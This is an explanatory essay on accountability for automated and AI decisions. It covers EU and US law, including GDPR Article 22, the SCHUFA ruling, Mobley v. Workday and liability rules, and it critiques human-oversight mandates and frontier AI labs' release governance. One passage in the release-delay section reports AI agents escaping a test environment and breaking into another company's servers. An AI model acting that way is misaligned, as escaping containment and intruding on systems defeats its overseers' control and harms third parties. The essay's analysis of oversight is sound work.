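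If a vendor has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028, and then to avoid changing its review screen.

The amendments also weakened a separate duty, already in force, to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires training for those who oversee high-risk systems, and the updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps its wording on competence, authority and support.

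### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

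Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, so a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by paying someone to sign each one. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The bank's loan officer can change a refusal but sees only a summary screen, so the electrician could reasonably argue that the decision was solely automated.

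The most important ruling on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

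In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the customer would have a right to information from the bank, which generally did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. By treating the score as a decision, the court placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which knew how it worked.

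The ruling does not release the bank from its own duties or prohibit credit scores. A scoring company must qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards it requires. The judgment leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. Suppose two banks each refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, one after reading every file and the other by following the score without further thought. The SCHUFA ruling relied on how often banks followed the score, which would be the same for both. Another court might still treat the first bank differently, because its staff could show that they had decided for themselves.

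Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, which AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised as a move away from the general ban. An early compromise draft among national governments dropped the proposed restructuring of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

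### Why no company sees the whole system

SCHUFA and the lender formed a short supply chain. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes longer ones, in which several companies supply data, models, cloud computing and applications that work together only when someone uses the service. The outcome depends on all of them, but each company controls only its own part and may know little about companies beyond its immediate suppliers and customers.

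The bank in the electrician's case can see its loan files and the vendor's scores, but not how the model supplier trained the model that misread the statements. The supplier may not know that anyone uses the model for lending. If it updates the model, the vendor's product may start making different mistakes even though neither the vendor nor the bank has changed anything. The bank may also be too small a customer to demand an explanation, or too dependent on the product to stop using it.

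Thompson's advice to ask what each person caused and willed is harder to follow across a chain of companies. An investigator looking into one organisation can interview the manager who set the quota and read the emails. If five companies are involved, the investigator needs records from all of them, some perhaps in other countries, and each company can refuse to share its own.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for many free and open-source components. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes on the provider's duties. These rules should help the provider get information, but a rejected applicant would still have to find out that the provider exists.

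### Caps and indemnities

Contracts between these companies determine who bears the cost once one of them has paid. A liability cap limits how much the vendor owes its customer, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Large AI suppliers commonly offer indemnities for copyright claims, but these do not cover an employer's losses when its screening tool discriminates.

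Most contracts are confidential, so there is little evidence about them. The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88% of the AI vendors in its data capped their own liability, while only 38% capped their customers'. These contracts are not a random sample, and large customers can often negotiate better than standard terms.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. Suppose an employer pays $60,000 a year for a screening tool and settles a discrimination claim for $1.5 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the employer can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, or 4% of the settlement. If the rejected applicants can sue the vendor directly, the cap does not protect the vendor from their claims.

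Low caps also weaken a vendor's financial reason to help reviewers catch mistakes. In this example, the vendor would owe no more for a $1.5 million error than for a $60,000 one. It would still risk losing customers, but only if they traced the error to its product. An employer with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on discrimination claims, access to error rates and the right to audit the tool. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the employment law firm Duane Morris, also advises employers to review their warranties, indemnities and audit rights.

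### Mobley v. Workday

A case against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, is the leading test of a vendor's direct liability. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and in 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

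American discrimination laws mostly bind employers, so Mobley had to explain why they should bind a software company. His lawyers argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported this argument. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the theory to proceed. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes her decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability, which is similar to the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA.

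In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026, she also kept most of the claims under California law. Workday had argued that it could not be liable if the employer using its software was not. According to Duane Morris, the court answered that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The plaintiffs live in various states, but they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools in California. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the company's headquarters there was enough for the state claims to continue.

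None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated. They decided which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the proposed wider classes could include millions. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to assess job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

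Under this argument, the human reviewer serves as a defence for the vendor. If it succeeds, applicants may have to bring separate claims over thousands of jobs at hundreds of employers, and few people would pay for a lawsuit over one rejection. A pattern visible only across many decisions would then be much harder to bring to court.

Workday has a substantial point about evidence. Customers choose whether to switch on the three features in dispute, and Workday says there is no evidence that most of the 15,000 were scored by those features. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and their expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

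Workday also points out, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Employers reject most applicants with or without AI, so applicants to both groups would report rejections even if the software were badly biased. It would be more useful to compare how often each employer rejected older and younger applicants before and after it switched a feature on.

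Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. HR Dive reports that Workday also challenged the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm older people. Two federal appeals courts have read the law this way. The age claim is still in the case.

Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has reduced its own enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory of discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Some states have done the opposite and strengthened protections. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according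 to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Injuries count, rejections do not

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue a vendor, but only for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

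Suppose a hospital's AI system clears a scan that shows a tumour, and a doctor agrees. If the system was defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake, and it cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The doctor's review therefore gives the manufacturer much less protection than Workday hopes to get from its customers' recruiters.

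The patient would still have to prove a defect. Every diagnostic tool misses some tumours, and one that misses 5%, as its manual warned, may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or a causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

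The electrician would get no compensation under these rules, because they cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination alone or purely financial losses such as a lost loan. The Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose a loan or a job because of a faulty system must rely mainly on privacy law, equality law and whatever their national courts allow.

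### A rejected applicant sues

Suppose a retailer in California receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs, 800 of them from people over 40. A vendor's tool recommends rejecting 560 of the older applicants (70%) and 600 of the 1,200 younger ones (50%). A recruiter reviews these 1,160 recommendations, spending an average of 90 seconds on each, and approves all but 20. One of the rejected applicants, a 52-year-old forklift driver, sues for age discrimination.

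The recruiter is closest to the decision but probably not a useful defendant, because federal discrimination laws generally make the employer liable rather than its individual employees. The recruiter is more likely to be a witness, though the retailer could still dismiss them. Reading the files more slowly might not have revealed the problem, because each rejection could look reasonable on its own. The pattern appears only in the totals, where older applicants passed the screen 60% as often as younger ones.

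The retailer is the obvious defendant. In a disparate-impact claim, the driver does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, and the retailer can't avoid liability by blaming software it chose to use. It could still win by showing that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as a forklift licence, but it would need the vendor to explain how the tool ranks people.

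The driver could also sue the vendor as the retailer's agent, relying on the rulings in Mobley. That claim is stronger if the tool effectively made the decision, so the vendor will try to show that the recruiter made it. Both sides will use the same log. The driver's lawyer can argue that 90 seconds per file and a 98% approval rate suggest nominal review. The vendor can reply that most recommendations were sound and that the recruiter reversed 20 of them. The log can't settle the dispute, for the same reason that approval rates couldn't in the online marketplace.

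A claim against the underlying model's supplier would be much harder, since the supplier had no part in hiring and may not have known about the retailer. The driver would also need evidence from several places.

| What the driver needs to know | Who holds the evidence | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tool scored the application | Retailer and vendor | A record of which features were on that day |
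| Whether the recruiter exercised judgment | Retailer | Reasons for agreeing with the tool |
| How the tool produced the score | Vendor, perhaps the model supplier | The version in use at the time |
| Whether older applicants did worse | Retailer, with the vendor's help | Applicants' ages |

American courts can order the parties to hand over such evidence, but usually only after the driver has made a plausible case without it. Group claims matter partly because a single driver knows about only one rejection, while lawyers for a group can look for a pattern in everyone's results.

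In Germany, the driver would sue the retailer under equality law. Once the driver had shown facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer would have to prove there was none. The driver could also ask both companies for information under the GDPR. The vendor itself might have to explain its scoring if the retailer drew strongly on the score, as SCHUFA's customers did. In 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company cannot refuse such an explanation just by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

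Once the AI Act's rules apply, the German retailer would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If an applicant complains later than that, the retailer may already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law requires it to keep them.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Workday's defence is an example of what Ben Green warned about in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement.

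Green argues that people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides can introduce errors and biases of their own. Policies that rely on people to correct algorithms therefore depend on an ability that research has not found. Green adds that these policies make it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own, because they offer assurance that a person will catch its mistakes. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to be in control.

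Green proposes that governments put the burden on institutions rather than treat the individual official as the main safeguard. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

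For the retailer's tool, such evidence might come from a trial in which recruiters reviewed applications with known errors in the recommendations. If they reversed only 10% of the wrong rejections with 90 seconds per application, the retailer could not list their review as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time, improve the tool or do without it. Green wrote about government, and applying the proposal to private companies would require a different kind of approval, perhaps from a regulator.

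The first step of the argument is somewhat too strong. The students who checked circuit boards after a robot still found most of the defects it had missed, and Kentucky's judges often rejected the state's advice. But results vary so much with the task, the time available and the reviewer's incentives that a legislature cannot assume review will work where nobody has tested it. This weaker claim is enough to support Green's proposal.

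The second step is harder to test, because we can't observe which systems governments would have rejected if no official had been there to sign. Vendors and agencies point to the human reviewer when someone challenges them, as Workday, SCHUFA and UnitedHealth have. This shows that the reviewer is useful as a defence, but not that oversight mandates caused anyone to adopt a bad system.

### A defined job for the human

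Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add people carelessly, but take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a flexible person to an inflexible algorithm and expect the strengths of both. The combination can instead create new failures, such as when the person stops paying attention because the machine is usually right.

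They also point out that existing law already affects whether organisations involve people, sometimes by accident. A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions, for example, gives a company a reason to add a person, whatever that person does. They propose deciding what the human is for and then regulating the whole system of people, machines and organisation. They look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for examples, and treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as one to avoid.

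Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles. Five of them would require very different things of the retailer's recruiter.

| Role | What the recruiter would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | The full application, time to read it and power to reverse the result |
| Justifying the decision | Knowledge of the real reasons for it |
| Protecting the applicant's dignity | A chance to listen to the applicant |
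| Slowing the process down | A delay before rejections go out |
| Being accountable | Enough control to make the blame fair |

A recruiter with 90 seconds per file can slow the process slightly and put a name on the result, but will catch few errors and may not know the real reasons for it. If the law requires human oversight without specifying the reviewer's role, the retailer can provide the cheapest of these roles and claim credit for the most valuable one. A rule that specified the role would let a regulator check whether the conditions for it were met.

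*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics of computation to distinguish a person who can only stop a machine, a person who makes one final choice, and a person who works back and forth with it. In the paper's example, a route planner might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, a list to choose from, or a series of questions throughout the planning. Closer involvement makes the process easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the result mixes many contributions from both sides.

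A legislature that wants a clearly responsible person might therefore choose the arrangement in which that person understands and influences the decision least. The retailer has done roughly this by having its recruiter sign every rejection, which makes it easy to find out who approved one but much harder to learn why the tool recommended it.

### The human as someone to appeal to

Defenders of oversight mandates can reply that even an imperfect reviewer gives people something to contest. If the law requires a person to decide, an applicant can ask who it was, what they read and why they agreed with the algorithm. If nobody read the file, the company has broken a rule, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. Without the requirement, the company could truthfully answer that no person was involved and none had to be.

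Some of the cases support this reply. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its promise that clinicians would decide, and Cigna's rapid denials caused a scandal largely because many states require a doctor's review. In both cases, critics could measure what the company did against the human judgment it was expected to provide.

But the standard helped only after reporters or lawyers obtained internal records, and most patients never appeal. A right to contest corrects few errors if the people affected don't know an AI system was involved, can't get the evidence or can't afford a lawyer. It also does little for people like the forklift driver, whose rejection may look reasonable on its own.

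The reply is still right that people need someone to appeal to, but that person need not be the one who approves every recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR already lets people demand human intervention after certain automated decisions. A reviewer who handles only contested cases has fewer files, hears from the person affected and can begin with the original documents. The retailer could provide such a reviewer without claiming that 90-second approvals make its tool safe.

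Green's demand for evidence would then apply to the routine approvals. The retailer could count its recruiter's review as a safeguard only if it could show that the recruiter catches a useful share of wrong rejections. Otherwise, the law should treat those rejections as automated, with the explanations and rights of appeal that automated decisions require. The retailer would have to either pay for real review or admit that it has none. The burden of proof would fall on the retailer, which set the recruiter's workload, rather than on an applicant who has seen only a rejection email.

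## Who can delay or stop a release inside an AI company?

Companies that build the strongest AI models have to check the model itself before customers can use it, whereas the retailer's recruiter checks individual recommendations from a finished system. Their engineers also review AI-written code, but a bad code change is usually easier to reverse than the release of a model that can help people carry out attacks. Safety staff test the model and report on its risks, and for them the equivalent of overriding a recommendation is getting the company to delay the release.

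Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability and plans stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Someone has to decide whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are good enough.

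### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues comment on it, and the company usually asks outside experts to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any release that depends on it.

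They must send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Employees who criticise a report therefore know that directors will see their criticism, though only after the decision.

The officer's duties include approving releases, which might amount to a veto. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer the chief executive can replace is in a much weaker position than one who answers to the board.

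The board and the Trust have an explicit veto in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that models like its own pose a high risk, but argue that releasing another adds little risk because competitors' models are already just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both bodies must approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here because a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to find the argument convincing. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

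Timing limits these checks. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve or reject the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. They can publish a strongly critical review, but the company may already have released the model by then.

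### OpenAI's advisers and its board

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one year at a time and can decide without consulting them, so the group cannot hold up a decision by delaying its recommendation.

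To keep their seat, a member who argues against a lucrative release may need the approval of the person they opposed. Members can take this risk into account even if nobody has ever lost a seat this way.

OpenAI's board has broader power on paper than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse any decision where necessary. The committee has had authority to delay launches since 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials obtained.

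A company's board can normally overrule or replace its chief executive, so the frameworks matter most in determining what directors learn and when. Anthropic's directors automatically receive staff objections to a Risk Report. OpenAI promises its committee "visibility into processes", which does not necessarily include being told about each disagreement. Directors also need enough technical knowledge to question what they are told. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, has added to its board Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests until 2021.

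These rules may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal obligations in California and the EU, still refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of who approves releases.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits the release of a model that has reached one of its capability levels only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities, but it doesn't say to whom. It also doesn't identify the governance function, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision belongs to a safety committee, a product executive or Google's directors.

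In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentator calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment. Google may have a strong committee that it prefers not to describe. But without a description, outsiders cannot tell when the company bypasses the committee or changes its membership.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
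|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside experts where needed |
| Who advises | Other staff, usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | An unnamed "governance function" |
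| Who can overrule them | Board and Trust, if competitors' risks are a major part of the argument; otherwise unstated | Board | Unstated |
| What the board learns | Each Risk Report, the decision and staff comments | What its committee sees or asks for | Unstated |
| What outsiders learn | A public report, with outside review in some cases | Test results for major releases, with outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Governments may hear of a serious unsolved risk |
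| How safety staff are paid and promoted | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The last row matters because targets and performance reviews can discourage staff from using a power they formally have, as NaviHealth's former case managers described. These frameworks would allow an AI company to pay its safety staff a bonus for launching on time, or to give them shares that lose value when a launch slips. The company could also protect their pay from both pressures, and outsiders would not know.

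### What a month's delay costs

Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $600 million in sales. Releasing the model now would carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and the extra testing would remove that risk. Waiting prevents $1 billion of damage on average, so it is worth the cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, waiting saves it $100 million on average, so a chief executive who considered only the company's finances would release the model.

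OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard shareholders' profits in such decisions, so they should use the $1 billion figure. The chief executive reports to them but also has to raise money, keep customers and pay for computing. Safety staff who want to delay or stop a release must persuade an executive who would have to explain the missing $600 million.

Competition makes delaying a release more expensive, and it also makes the delay look less useful, because one company's delay may prevent little harm if another is about to release an equally dangerous model. Anthropic gives this as its reason for changing its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from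 the higher standard it thinks the whole industry should meet, and it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The argument may be correct for any one company, but two companies can each use it to justify a release by pointing to the other. This diffuses responsibility between organisations, even if neither is careless. Anthropic does promise to delay as long as necessary if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that is the situation in which it loses least by waiting.

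All three frameworks let a competitor's weaker safeguards influence the decision, but under different conditions. Anthropic requires approval from its board and Trust. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges this publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and remains more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind treats the safeguards on other companies' models as one factor in its assessment and requires no extra approval.

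Companies do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month it paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring increased the computing it needed by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest level of danger for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that rating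 and described the stronger safeguards it would require.

The pause shows that a chief executive with the final say can stop work quickly, without convincing a committee. But it followed a public security failure that had already given the company more reason to stop, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when safety staff have a private worry and nothing has yet gone wrong.

### What earlier ethics teams reported

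Interviews with people who did similar work before the current race suggest that this difference matters. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with industry staff who worked on the fairness and social effects of AI. The staff described incentives that conflicted with their work, unclear accountability, and companies that acted mostly in response to outside pressure such as bad press.

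*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) identified three obstacles to ethics work in technology companies. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and staff found it hard to express ethical problems as numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships staff relied on to make changes. Because few formal procedures supported them, people who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups.

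Safety teams at today's leading companies have some advantages that most of the earlier ethics staff lacked: written thresholds, test results and a formal place in the release process. Reorganisation is still a concern, though. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

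Both interview studies relied on people willing to talk about a frustrating job, and neither can show how often a company ignored a warning that proved right. They do describe a risk that formal decision rights don't remove, which is that an employee with the right to object may still expect to suffer for it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026 drew public attention to this problem. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, they published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

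OpenAI replied the next day that it had "parted ways" with the researchers after what it called a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and committed a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what each had done.

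The researchers' account centres on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

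Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that it gave their handling of information as the reason, and that METR was there at OpenAI's invitation. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The public evidence can't settle either question. The messages and the wording of the policy would help show whether the researchers broke the rules. A comparison with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff outside safety would help show whether that was the real reason.

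The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that were normal until the dismissals. OpenAI has good reasons to protect secrets, since details of its security could help an attacker, and a company that never enforced its rules would soon find it harder to let outside evaluators in. But if staff can't tell which conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they are safest saying less. That uncertainty raises their *R* in the override model, whatever OpenAI intended.

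The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group. The board committee is better placed to examine the dispute, because the framework lets it demand information from those leaders.

### What outside rules add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the leading AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can take the report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an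 anonymous internal channel.

The statute's list does not include private evaluators, so the law would probably not protect a researcher who shared confidential details with METR against company policy. It could protect a researcher who took evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. The law therefore protects formal warnings better than the routine exchanges through which outside evaluators learn what to test.

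SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore break the law by ignoring a safety officer's veto if its published framework grants one, but a chief executive who has the final decision under the framework can lawfully overrule every safety adviser. This gives companies a reason to keep binding documents vague. Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate documents to meet their legal obligations, and their voluntary frameworks explain more fully who makes decisions.

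New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). California allows 15 days in most cases. A fast report could help other companies prevent the same accident, but the requirement applies only after an incident, so it can't stop the release that led to it. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

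The federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| Measure | Starts | What it adds | Does it let anyone stop a release? |
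|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Whistleblower protection, published frameworks, incident reports | No, though a company must follow its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No, the 72-hour duty begins after an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | No, an auditor checks and reports |
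| White House commitments | End of 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not by themselves; the minimum standards could add this |

The EU's AI Act goes further, since it allows the European Commission to restrict a model's access to the European market.

Duties to report can still delay a release indirectly. A chief executive may hesitate to overrule the safety team knowing that an auditor will read its objections. Anthropic's executives similarly know that the board will see staff comments. The fines add little pressure. In the example above, a $1 million fine is less than a day's lost sales, so a company would fear the publicity, or the loss of a customer or an insurer, far more.

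### One executive or several vetoes?

There is a good case for making one executive responsible for each release. Thompson's proposal to name the people who oversee an organisation's design supports this, because a named executive cannot blame a committee. A chief executive can also give the safety team more staff, more computing or another month, whereas a director with only a veto has to decide on the evidence available. Naumov and Tao's theorem implies that if several people could each have stopped a release, they will share responsibility when it goes wrong.

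This arrangement is weak because the executive is also responsible for revenue. Holding them accountable after a catastrophe would come too late for the people harmed, and no penalty the company could impose would match the damage. Someone who could stop a release without losing money or their job would judge the risk in a way closer to how the public would.

Suppose 5 of a company's next 100 planned releases are unsafe, and each reviewer recognises 70% of the unsafe ones and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones.

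| Who can stop a release | Unsafe releases stopped, out of 5 | Safe releases delayed, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One executive | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Any of three people who judge independently | 4.9 | 26 |
| Any of three people who always reach the same conclusion | 3.5 | 9.5 |

Two extra vetoes stop about 1.4 more unsafe releases and delay about 16 more safe ones. The extra vetoes are worth having if an unsafe release does more than about 12 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. A release that could help someone start an epidemic easily meets that threshold, but one that might give users wrong tax advice may not. So it makes sense to reserve vetoes for catastrophic risks and leave ordinary product flaws to the executive.

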